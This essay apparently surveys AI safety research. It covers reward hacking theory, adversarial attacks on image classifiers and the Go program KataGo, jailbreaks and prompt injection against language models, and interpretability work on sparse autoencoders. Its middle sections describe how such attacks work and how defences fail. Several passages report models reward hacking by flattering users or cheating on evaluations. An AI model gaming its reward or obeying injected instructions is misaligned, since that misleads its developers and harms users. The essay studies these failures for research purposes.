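| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the proxy prefers the attic alone to the other two rooms together |
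| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: the proxy prefers the attic and bedroom to the kitchen alone |

In the first row, the designer can safely leave out the kitchen only because the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. The pair becomes hackable if the robot can also act at random. If it always cleans the attic and nothing else, it earns 1 on both the proxy and the true reward. If it always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten, it averages 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the true reward. The proxy therefore ranks the worse policy higher.

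The main theorem is that if the agent may use any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two reward functions gives every policy the same expected reward. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state. By adjusting those frequencies slightly, an agent can nearly always give up a little of one reward to get more of the other.

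The theorem assumes finitely many states and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. It still holds if the designer considers only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or nearly free of randomness. If the designer allows only a finite list of policies, other unhackable proxies always exist. In *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, a 2025 summary of the paper, Skalse doubted this would help in practice, because such a proxy can be almost identical to the true reward.

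The assumptions fit an LLM fairly well. An LLM samples each word from a probability distribution, and if the state is the whole text so far, a reward for the finished answer depends only on the last state and action. Developers usually limit how far RLHF can move an LLM from the starting model. According to Skalse's summary, the theorem also covers policies close to a given base policy, so this limit does not make a reward model unhackable in the formal sense.

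The theorem is rather weak as guidance for a developer, though, because a pair counts as hackable even if the loss is tiny or training would never find the policies concerned. Skalse and colleagues called their definition "arguably too strict". The definition also treats the two reward functions symmetrically, so a dishwashing robot's proxy counts as hackable if some policy solves climate change but leaves the dishes dirty. The paper cites an experiment by Alexander Pan and colleagues in which agents hacked imperfect proxies in five of nine settings. It recommends that developers train a system with learned rewards in a controlled setting and test it before deploying it.

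Other researchers have since weakened the definition. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Laidlaw, the Berkeley researcher behind AssistanceZero, and colleagues start from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and require the proxy to be correlated with the true reward under that policy. The proxy is hackable if optimising it yields less true reward than the base policy does. Suppose an LLM, taken as the base policy, earns a true reward of 5 before training and 7 afterwards, although another policy with a slightly lower proxy score would have earned 8. The proxy is hackable under Skalse's definition but not under Laidlaw's. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts the weaker definition and proves, under certain assumptions, that its corrected reward functions are not hackable, a result that is almost never possible under Skalse's definition.

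People who work with LLMs use the term "reward hacking" more loosely. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a meaning close to Skalse's, in which a model earns high reward in training through behaviour its developers did not want, such as flattering the user. Others use the term for any cheating on a task. METR uses it this way in a footnote quoted in a comment on the post, but notes that models receive no reward for their scores on its evaluations. It treats cheating on those evaluations as evidence that the models learned to cheat in training, where cheating did earn reward.

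### How much theory can promise

In a reply under his 2025 post, Skalse wrote that the agenda could get "pretty close to solving outer alignment", which is the problem of giving an AI system the right objective. He expected the theory either to show how reward learning can solve the problem and prove that the method works, or to explain why it can't. He thought researchers could develop a mathematical theory of outer alignment in perhaps one to three years, without counting help from AI systems that prove theorems. He acknowledged that the agenda does not address whether a trained system actually pursues the objective its designers gave it, which may be the bigger problem.

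Chan, by contrast, had come to see mathematical guarantees as too weak to be useful. Skalse accepts that theoretical estimates of how much data a method needs are usually far too high, but argues that they can still help researchers choose between methods. If one method's estimate grows much faster than another's as problems get larger, that method will probably need more data in practice too. This is a reasonable defence of theory as a guide to research, but comparing methods doesn't provide the numerical safety guarantees Skalse wanted.

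Another objection is that the assumptions are too idealized, which weakens positive results more than negative ones. If a method cannot guarantee a good reward function in a small, fully visible world with unlimited data, a developer should not expect the method alone to guarantee one in a messier world. But a guarantee that a system is safe is only as reliable as its assumptions about the raters and the environment. Most of Skalse's results on IRL and reward hacking are negative, so they are fairly secure, but developers mainly learn from them what they cannot rely on.

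The hacking theorem also avoids the assumption that Turner came to regret. It compares any two policies that training might produce, so it does not require an agent to be optimal or to care about reward. But like Turner's theorems, it shows that something is possible, not how likely it is. Skalse and colleagues suggested in 2022 that future work should weight each pair of policies by the chance that training would lead from one to the other. Researchers would have to run experiments to estimate those chances.

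## Adversarial robustness: from image classifiers and game players to language models

Skalse proved that failures are possible, whereas researchers who study adversarial robustness search for them by choosing inputs meant to make a system fail and checking whether it still behaves correctly.

Adam Gleave's slides *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) begin with the standard example, a photograph that an image classifier labels "panda" with 57.7% confidence. An attacker who knows the network can calculate how each pixel affects its error, then shift every pixel slightly in the direction that increases it. People still see a panda, but the network now labels the picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

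Researchers usually limited how much the attacker could change each pixel, such as by 8 steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, so that the altered picture would still show the same object. They could then report one number, the network's accuracy under the strongest attack they could find.

### Why students took it up as safety work

Anyone could attack an image classifier, whereas much of the work on assistance games and impact measures concerned machines that nobody had built. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) recommended adversarial examples as a concrete safety problem that researchers could address in the short term and that was hard enough to need serious effort. The practical danger was also easy to see. In *Machine Learning Security at ICLR 2017*, Krakovna (2017) reported that altered images still fooled classifiers after being printed and photographed,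 and worried that self-driving cars might fail to recognise pedestrians.

The topic also fitted the safety agenda of the time. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* included distributional shift, in which a system meets inputs unlike its training data, among its five problems, and an attacker can be seen as an extreme source of such inputs. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gave a more scientific reason to study robustness. Some image classifiers were more accurate than people on ordinary pictures but no better than guessing under attack, so robustness measured a kind of progress that accuracy did not.

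Gleave, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, explained his choice of topic in an August 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave*. Programs that beat people at games still failed in surprising ways, and he thought AI researchers cared more about flashy results than reliability. He gave only a 10% to 20% chance that human-level AI would be a small step from the techniques of the day. The case for his topic therefore depended on the problem persisting after the systems he could study were replaced. He also guessed, correctly, that learning from large amounts of unlabelled data might make it much easier to teach machines what people value.

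### Hendrycks and the corrupted photographs

Dan Hendrycks received his first degree in 2018 and his Berkeley doctorate in 2022, according to Wikipedia's *Dan Hendrycks*. His supervisors were Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, and Dawn Song. Most of his thesis, *Machine Learning Safety* (Hendrycks, 2022), concerns image classifiers.

Its best-known benchmark is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks built with Thomas Dietterich. They applied 75 common corruptions, including noise, blur and simulated weather, to the test pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Researchers train a network on clean pictures and test it on the corrupted ones. Because the list of corruptions is fixed, researchers can't report only the ones that suit their method, and its length makes the benchmark harder to game. But no attacker chooses the corruptions, so a network can do well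 on ImageNet-C and still mistake the altered panda for a gibbon.

Another of his datasets was closer to an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues collected unaltered photographs that one family of networks misclassified, and found that vision transformers, which have a very different design, also did poorly on them. He also trained networks to recognise unfamiliar inputs. A classifier for cats and dogs trained with a few outliers, such as rhinos and telephones, became less confident about other unfamiliar things, such as emojis and aeroplanes.

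One chapter reports that first training a network on a large general dataset raised its accuracy under deliberate attack by about 10 percentage points over the previous best. It also notes that other researchers had often defeated new defences soon after publication. The only widely trusted defence was adversarial training, in which developers repeatedly attack the network as it learns and train it on the altered images.

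Hendrycks moved towards language models while still a student. By 2020 he was testing how well they performed on unfamiliar genres and longer reviews. He then helped build a dataset that tests models on ideas from several ethical traditions, and used a model trained on it to block harmful actions by agents in text adventure games. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) revised the field's agenda partly in response to large models and kept robustness as one of four main problems.

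Hendrycks went on to direct the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation. In 2024 he co-wrote HarmBench, a standard test of whether LLMs refuse harmful requests under attack. Like ImageNet-C, HarmBench is a fixed public test on which researchers can compare methods. Testing a model on blurred photographs reveals little about whether a chatbot will refuse a harmful request, so the question of robustness and the skill of building benchmarks carried over to LLMs better than the earlier benchmarks did.

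### Gleave and the Go program

Gleave was a doctoral student from 2017 to 2022, according to his CV. Half of his thesis, *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning*, is about reward learning. It includes EPIC, a measure of the distance between reward functions, which Skalse later compared with STARC. The other half is about *adversarial policies*, which are opponents trained to make another agent fail. An attacker can seldom edit what a robot's camera records, but may be able to walk in front of the robot and behave strangely.

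Gleave and colleagues first beat simulated humanoid robots this way. Those robots were worse than people at their games, so they may have lost only because they were weak. To test this, the team chose KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo had learned by playing against itself and, like AlphaGo, used a neural network and search.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained their adversary as follows:

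1. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves.
2. When it planned ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query the network but could not see its internal numbers.
3. It began against an early, weak version of KataGo. Once it won often enough, it faced stronger versions, and then versions that searched further ahead.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. After the team added a rule against such passes, the adversary lost all 1,000 games it played.

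Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the patched program, and the new adversary exploited a different weakness. It led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture. The table gives the results against unpatched KataGo.

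| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

When it searches 4,096 positions per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Searching 10 million positions takes over an hour per move, even on expensive home computers. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

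The adversary had not become good at Go, since human amateurs could beat it. But a Go expert on the team learned its strategy by studying its games, and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server without a computer's help. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. A program could therefore be far better than any person on average and still lose to a plan that a beginner would see through.

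### What happened when defences were added

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the old adversary won none of 50 games against a version of KataGo that searched only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the same version when it searched 4,096 positions per move, using a slightly different form of the ring attack.

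*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up that Gleave co-supervised, studied three defences. The first was the KataGo developers' own defence, after much more training. For the second, the team spent nine rounds alternately training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. For the third, they built a Go program around a vision transformer, in case KataGo's type of network was causing the weakness. They then tested each program against a newly trained adversary.

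| Defence | Adversary's win rate at 65,536 positions per move |
|---|---|
| Practice from known attack positions | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, a separately trained adversary won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Practice against a known attack took few resources and was effective, but it did not generalise, even to other versions of the ring attack that people find equally easy to answer. One adversary also found an unrelated trick, inducing KataGo to give away two stones.

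Tseng and colleagues thought a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program robust, but finding new attacks in the nine rounds had taken 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. Go also ought to be an easy case, because the rules limit what an attacker can do and everyone agrees on who has won. Gleave said in *Exploitable by Default*, a March 2024 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that making attacks hard in Go was "not much consolation" for people trying to secure general-purpose systems.

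### A guarantee for small changes

Testing can show only that known attacks fail. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no attack within a certain budget could succeed. Their method turns an ordinary image classifier into a more stable one:

1. Make many copies of the picture and add random noise to every pixel, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
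2. Let the ordinary classifier label each copy.
3. Return the most common label.

Let p_A be the probability of the most common label and p_B that of the runner-up. No change to the picture smaller than R can alter the result, where

R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the area to its left. Suppose σ = 0.5, and the classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies "panda" and 10% "gibbon". Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) about −1.28,

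R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64

The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel brightness, where brightness runs from 0 to 1. An attacker limited to a change of size 0.64 could alter one pixel by about 163 of the 255 brightness steps, or 1,000 pixels by about 5 steps each.

The guarantee works because the noisy copies of the original picture overlap heavily with those of the altered one. If the classifier labels 90% of the first group "panda", it must also give that label to many of the second. Cohen and colleagues found that in the worst case the share falls to Φ(1.28 − size / σ), where Φ(x) is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of x. After a change of size 0.3, at least 75% of the copies still get the label "panda". At 0.64 the share can fall to 50%, and "gibbon" could become the most common label.

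The proof holds for any classifier, including networks of any size. On ImageNet, the method guaranteed a correct label for 49% of pictures against changes of up to 0.5, but for only 12% against changes of up to 3. Protecting against larger changes requires more noise, which also hides what is in the picture, so accuracy without any attack fell from 67% at the first setting to 44% at the second. The probabilities are estimated from a finite number of noisy copies, so there is a small chance that a guarantee is wrong.

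### Why text has no ready counterpart

The certificate uses distance as a stand-in for meaning. A picture of a panda that changes by less than 0.64 should still show a panda, so its label should stay the same. In text, adding the word "not" can reverse an instruction, while a paraphrase can replace every word and keep the meaning. Words also can't be shifted by a hundredth, as pixels can. Researchers did develop certificates for text classifiers, including a 2019 certificate against word substitutions cited in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025), but a guarantee about swapping words does not cover someone who writes a new request.

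Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, identify a deeper difference between attacks on image classifiers and attacks on LLMs. Replacing a cat with a dog is not an interesting attack on a classifier, because the right label changes with the picture. But developers want an LLM never to give instructions for a bomb, whatever the user types. The attacker has no original text to stay close to, so there is no natural limit on how much to change. Even a proof that the model resists all small changes to every request in a test set would not cover the requests that attackers go on to write.

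Pixel budgets and the certificates that depend on them therefore largely do not apply to LLM text. They still apply to image classifiers, where researchers have not solved even the small-change problem after a decade of work, as Rando and colleagues point out.

### Whether language models made the problem harder

LLMs fail under attack in two main ways. In a *jailbreak*, a user gets a model to help with something harmful that its developer trained it to refuse. In a *prompt injection*, an LLM agent reads a document or web page containing an attacker's instructions and follows them.

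Rando and colleagues argue that adversarial robustness is now a harder problem to define, solve and measure. Two of them, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, had spent years breaking defences for image classifiers. Nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer, so researchers often use another LLM to judge answers. A defence that filters answers in much the same way as the judge can then score almost perfectly while letting through the harmful answers the judge misses. Automated searches could find nearly the worst attack on an image classifier, but human experts still found stronger text attacks than automated searches did, so developers could not easily train LLMs against the worst case. Companies also change their models without notice, which makes results hard to reproduce.

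Rando and colleagues also discuss objections to their position. One is that pixel budgets were always artificial, and researchers may have moved on to the real problem. Another is that refusal may be simpler than classification, because some answers are wrong in every context. A third is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. They accept that typical behaviour may have improved, but see little improvement in the worst case. They want researchers who seek scientific understanding to return to small, well-defined problems, and *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) makes a similar recommendation.

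The older field's most useful contribution is its way of testing, in which a defence earns trust only after someone who knows how it works has tried hard to defeat it. For *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), researchers tested 12 published LLM defences this way. Attackers who adapted to the defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original papers had mostly reported success rates near zero. Similarly, KataGo's defences stopped the old adversary but not a retrained one. The researchers judged the testing of LLM defences to be worse than the testing of image defences had been a decade earlier, because most developers of new defences no longer faced strong, adaptive attackers.

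Gleave now runs FAR.AI, a research non-profit that tests the safeguards of LLMs, and has advised more people entering AI safety to do a doctorate. He spent most of a decade convinced that robustness was close to unsolvable. In a 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, he said defenders now seemed to have the advantage in one area, stopping LLMs from giving detailed help with harmful requests over a long conversation. An attack on an image classifier has to change only one label, whereas an LLM that helps with a harmful project has to understand the request and keep cooperating for thousands of words, and a monitoring system can detect this at any point.

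His organisation's tests give this view some support. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI reported that the estimated cost of reliably defeating the safeguards of four leading models varied more than a hundredfold, and that two of the models withstood every attack in the test. But FAR.AI assumed an attacker who makes little effort for these estimates. It expected a skilled attacker who learns from each attempt, the kind that matters by the older field's standards, to find many more weaknesses. Days later, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) wrote that the safeguards on leading models "are not robust". Gleave's two statements are compatible if an advantage for defenders means that careful developers can make misuse slow and expensive, which is much less than the guarantee that Cohen and colleagues could give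 for a photograph.

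## Interpretability: from small networks to language models

A successful attack shows that a system has a weakness, but not what inside the system causes it. Interpretability researchers try to explain a network's behaviour by the numbers its artificial neurons compute and the strengths of the connections between them. In *mechanistic interpretability*, they try to work out from these parts what computation the network performs. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, contrasts this with behavioural methods, which examine only a model's inputs and outputs.

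Interpretability carried over to LLMs more fully than most topics that safety students chose before LLMs arrived. But Daniel Filan's doctorate, which also began before then, took a different approach from the one that became popular. By 2025, leading researchers had lost much of their confidence in the popular approach's main tool.

### Doubts about whether it could work in time

CHAI's *Daniel Filan Posts on Mechanistic Transparency for Machine Learning* (2018) announced a proposal for tools that would turn a trained network into something like pseudocode, a human-readable outline of a program. Developers could then check the outline for a routine that deceives people before running the system.

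One reader replied that programmers often find it easier to rewrite someone else's code than to understand it. Training that rewards only capability does nothing to make a network understandable, so a human-level system might have more interacting parts than any team could follow. Training for understandability as well would make a hard problem harder, and perhaps impossible.

In 2020, Shah added an argument about cost in reply to Filan's later post *An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment*. Chris Olah, a pioneer of the field, and his colleagues had spent several years on a single image classifier and were perhaps close to understanding it. Shah estimated that human effort already made up more than 99% of the cost of an image classifier that people understood. Even if that effort grew only in proportion to the network, a system people understood would cost about 100 times as much as one they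 didn't. Shah expected the effort to grow faster, and thought people might lack the concepts to describe a system more capable than themselves. Filan accepted that success was uncertain, but replied that few people had tried, so nobody knew how hard it was.

### Filan's search for modules

Filan was still teaching students about IRL and CIRL in the summer of 2018 (CHAI, 2018), and he later defended assistance games when others called them irrelevant. But his thesis, which he completed at Berkeley in spring 2024 under Stuart Russell, is about how neural networks work internally. His main worry, as he explains in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (Filan, 2024), was that two networks can behave identically in training and then pursue different goals in new situations. Developers who understood the networks' computation might be able to tell them apart in advance.

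If a network consisted of modules, as a well-written program does, people could study each module separately. Filan and his colleagues published their first results in *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), a few months before GPT-3 appeared, and extended them in *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021). They tested a network as follows:

1. Treat each neuron as a point and each connection as a line between two points. The weight of the line is the strength of the connection, ignoring its sign.
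2. Use a standard algorithm, spectral clustering, to divide the neurons into groups, usually 12, with strong connections inside groups and weak ones between them.
3. Score the division.
4. Shuffle the weights within each layer at random, then divide and score the shuffled network. Repeat this at least 50 times.

The score, called the n-cut, is

n-cut = Σ (weight leaving group i) / (total weight attached to group i)

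where a connection inside a group counts twice in the total, once for each end. A lower score means a cleaner division.

Suppose neurons a and b both feed neurons c and d, with weight 9 on the connections a–c and b–d and weight 1 on a–d and b–c. If the groups are {a, c} and {b, d}, each has a total weight of 20, of which 2 leaves the group, so the n-cut is 2/20 + 2/20 = 0.2. If a shuffle keeps the same weights but attaches both strong connections to a, the best possible division has an n-cut of about 1.05, and the difference comes from how the weights are arranged.

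Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives the average share of weight that leaves a group. The table shows this share for small networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, each network divided into ten groups. Filan pruned these networks, deleting 90% of their connections. He trained some with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training.

| Training images | Dropout | Weight leaving a group, trained | Weight leaving a group, shuffled | Networks that beat all 320 shuffles |
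|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | No | 71% | 74% | 10 of 10 |
| Handwritten digits | Yes | 67% | 74% | 10 of 10 |
| Clothing | No | 70% | 73% | 9 of 10 |
| Clothing | Yes | 65% | 73% | 10 of 10 |

The effect is consistent but modest, with about two-thirds of the weight still crossing between groups. It seems to come from learning. When Filan trained 20 networks on random images with random labels, which they failed to learn, none divided into groups more cleanly than all its shuffled versions. Ten other networks memorised a smaller set of random images, and each divided more cleanly than all its shuffled versions.

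Six large networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet also scored better than their shuffled versions. Results for smaller convolutional networks, which are designed for images, were less consistent and depended on the training method. Filan could make simple networks more modular by adjusting their initial weights, without making them less accurate, but this worked much less well on convolutional networks.

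Modules help people understand a network only if each one does something recognisable. Filan and his colleagues switched off one group of neurons at a time and compared the effect on accuracy with that of switching off random neurons. The groups were disproportionately likely to matter for accuracy, though they were not always more important on average. It was also easier to find images that activated a whole group at once than images that did so for random neurons. But the groups did not specialise in particular classes of picture, so researchers could not label one as the part that recognises shoes, for example.

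For the last part of the thesis, Filan worked with Gleave and Pavel Czempin on networks that predict reward in CoinRun, a video game in which the player earns 10 points for reaching a coin. The networks had low error on ordinary test frames. But the team constructed an image for which one network predicted a reward of 724, and the networks also predicted poorly when the player jumped up to the coin instead of falling onto it. Using standard interpretability tools, the team found that the networks did not properly represent the distance to the coin, but did not learn what they computed instead.

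Filan did not extend the clustering method to LLMs, and the thesis left open whether networks outside image processing are also modular. METR's *Daniel Filan* records that he later managed research at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and then assessed risks at METR, which he has since left.

### Features, circuits and superposition

Olah and his colleagues started with small parts of neural networks. They looked for *features*, the things in the input that part of a network responds to, and *circuits*, the connections that combine them. In one image classifier, they found a car detector that combined detectors for windows, car bodies and wheels.

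Researchers then took the same approach to transformers, the type of network used for LLMs, and found *induction heads*. These components look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that the same word will follow it again. If "Mrs Dalloway" has appeared earlier in a text, an LLM can use them to predict "Dalloway" the next time it reaches "Mrs".

A neuron in an LLM often responds to several unrelated things, which makes features hard to find. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. It can do so by giving each feature its own direction, a pattern of activity across many neurons.

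Two neurons can represent three features. Their activations mark a point on a flat surface, and each feature is an arrow of length 1 from the centre, with 120 degrees between any two arrows. To read a feature, the network measures how far the point lies along that feature's arrow. If only the first feature is present, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the network can treat negative readings as zero. If the first two are present together, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both look half as strong as they are. The arrangement works well as long as the features rarely occur together.

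A 2022 essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability papers, argued that researchers have to break activations into pieces they can understand independently, much as people understand a program by following its variables. From 2023 the most popular tool for this was the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a separate network that rebuilds an LLM's activations from a long list of possible features, using only a few at a time. If x is the list of activations, the rebuilt version is

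x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m + b

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ is how strongly that feature is active, m is the number of features and b is a constant. In one common version, training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of features with fᵢ > 0)

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations. The second is a penalty of λ for each active feature. Suppose λ = 0.1, and the error is 0.3 with one feature, 0.05 with two and 0 with three. The losses are then 0.4, 0.25 and 0.3, so the SAE's loss is lowest with two features, even though the copy is slightly imperfect. Researchers read the texts that activate each feature most strongly and try to name it.

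A low loss shows that a short list of directions can approximate the activations, but it doesn't show that the LLM uses these features.

Hopes for interpretability were still high. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that because of recent advances, interpretability might succeed before models became overwhelmingly powerful. By 2025, 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, estimated that mechanistic interpretability had grown from a handful of people to potentially hundreds in five years.

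### Google DeepMind's negative results

In spring 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that SAEs had failed a practical test, which was to detect harmful requests to an LLM. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, including Shah and the team's leader, Neel Nanda, reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious safety problems, they should already let researchers do something that was hard without them.

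The rival method was a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the LLM's activations with weights fitted to labelled examples. Smith and colleagues trained probes on the activations that 4,046 harmful and harmless prompts produced in Gemma 2, one of Google's open models. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, and some harmless ones contained alarming text but made an innocent request, such as for a count of its words. The main test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with different jailbreaks and different innocent requests.

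The team expected the linear probe to pick up accidental patterns in the training prompts. They thought a probe that used only a few SAE features would have to rely on the relevant concepts and so would work better on new prompts. They scored each probe by the probability that it would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one.

The linear probe scored 1.0 in training and above 0.999 on the new prompts. A single SAE feature could not fit the training examples. About 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse on the new prompts. Giving the SAE extra training on conversations closed only about half the gap. The SAE also lost information. When the team applied a linear probe to activations rebuilt by the SAE instead of the originals, the probe's score fell by about 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt and by 0.048 on new ones.

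SAEs did help the team find a fault in its data. Only the harmless prompts included questions, so a feature that responded to question marks was among the best at separating them from the harmful prompts. The team corrected this and similar faults before the main comparison, and the corrections probably helped the linear probe too.

The team would not have changed its plans because of one task, but other groups had also reported failures, and the few successes seemed to be in niche or contrived settings. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could match SAEs even at spotting faults in data. Smith and colleagues made basic research on SAEs a lower priority but kept SAEs as a tool, and suggested that the field had invested too much in them.

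### What their users answered

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who had used SAEs in several projects, valued the experiment but thought it was a mistake to blame the results on SAEs. He argued that even if an SAE broke activations down perfectly, a probe that used only a few of its features might not handle new prompts much better than a linear probe. In his view, the team had tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a small set of sensible concepts, a question that isn't specific to SAEs. He saw more promise for SAEs in cases where nobody can collect the right labels. He and his colleagues had earlier used SAE features to stop a classifier of short biographies from relying on gender, without any examples labelled by gender. Marks conceded that simply deleting gendered words had since worked well on the same task, so the task was easier than he had thought.

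A member of the DeepMind team replied that harmful intent is a concept people care about, so a large gap still counts against SAEs, whatever the cause. Marks had never relied on SAEs to list everything a model represents, but he agreed that people who had hoped for that should now expect much less.

In 2026, Peng, Movva and colleagues made a similar distinction in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. They accept that SAEs may be worse for acting on a known concept, such as harmful intent, but consider them especially powerful for finding concepts nobody thought to look for. The question-mark feature is a small example, though Kantamneni and colleagues' results suggest that other methods can compete with SAEs at finding such concepts too.

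In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested the original hope that SAEs would recover the true features, using artificial data built from features they had chosen. Three of four leading SAE designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. Real LLM activations may differ from artificial data, but this is strong evidence that an SAE can reconstruct data accurately without finding the right features. Researchers can still use SAEs to suggest ideas that they then check by other means, but they cannot use an SAE to support a claim that a model contains no dangerous feature, because it may have missed most of the model's features.

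### Students who joined after the first shift

A student who entered a US doctoral programme in autumn 2023 could reasonably have thought that they no longer risked choosing a topic that would become obsolete. ChatGPT was already out, SAEs worked on LLMs, and the area was growing quickly. DeepMind's results appeared in the student's fourth semester. Under Berkeley's rules, the qualifying examination would have been due two semesters later, so the student could still have changed the plan, but might have had to leave a finished paper out of the thesis.

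In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the two lead researchers on Kantamneni and colleagues' paper called their results "substantially more negative" than those they had posted a few months earlier. They still thought researchers could reasonably pursue a more ambitious kind of SAE, as long as they had a promising direction and did not assume that current SAEs worked well.

The effect on a thesis would have depended on what the student had done with SAEs. Smith and colleagues advised researchers to spend much less effort on lowering reconstruction error for a given number of active features, so a thesis made up of such improvements was at serious risk of losing its relevance. They wanted more work on why SAEs fail and how to measure the failures. A student who had learned to build careful datasets and compare methods on LLMs could move to that work, or to linear probes, without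 starting again.

Two of Filan's former interns took up interpretability work that depended less on any one tool. Stephen Casper, whom Filan (2023) interviewed for AXRP, was by then a doctoral student of Hadfield-Menell's at MIT. Casper had helped create a benchmark that tests whether interpretability tools can find Trojans, which are hidden faults that someone has planted in a network. Researchers can apply such a test to whatever tool replaces the SAE.

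The other was Nanda, who worked on circuits at Anthropic after the internship, as Filan mentions in another interview. Nanda had once hoped to reverse-engineer models completely. In July 2025 he told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that he now saw interpretability as one useful tool among many. Wiblin's summary describes this as a move from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". Chan had also grown more hopeful about interpretability, and left METR in 2023 to work on an ambitious version of it. He returned in August 2024 and later called leaving a mistake in hindsight.

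## Students who changed to the new systems early

Interpretability researchers could keep their subject and examine a new kind of network. Jan Leike, Ethan Perez and Erik Jenner came to LLMs by other routes. Leike finished a thesis on idealised agents in 2016, then turned to experiments with human feedback, which later became part of LLM training. Perez was already working on language models in 2019, before GPT-3. Jenner began a safety doctorate in 2022 leaning towards theory and moved towards experiments over the next 18 months.

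### Leike's ideal agent

Most reinforcement learning theory assumes that an agent can see everything relevant and can recover from its mistakes. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, dropped both assumptions. A robot that drives off a cliff, unlike an agent that loses a video game, may not get a second attempt. Leike wrote the thesis at the Australian National University. He wanted to know what it would mean to act well in an unknown world, even with unlimited computing power, and did not aim to produce practical programs.

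His supervisor, Marcus Hutter, had proposed an answer in the form of an ideal agent called AIXI. It starts with every environment that a computer program could simulate and gives each one a weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for that environment, so each extra bit halves the weight. AIXI lowers the weight of environments that predict its observations badly, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward across all the environments. No computer can run it exactly, but it was considered a gold standard.

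AIXI's starting weights, called its *prior*, depend on the choice of programming language, because a program that is short in one language may be long in another. The choice matters little in the long run for a system that only predicts, since the data correct its mistakes. But an agent's actions also affect which data it gets, and Leike proved that an agent with a bad prior can stay in a poor routine indefinitely.

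His proof starts with any routine a computer can carry out, such as "always stay in this room". For every environment, Leike constructs a twin that behaves identically as long as the agent follows the routine, but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. The *dogmatic prior* puts a share 1 − ε of the weight on the twins and only ε on the original mixture of environments. With rewards scaled so that the best possible future is worth 1, the two options are worth

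staying = V(stay)

leaving = ε × V(leave) + (1 − ε) × 0

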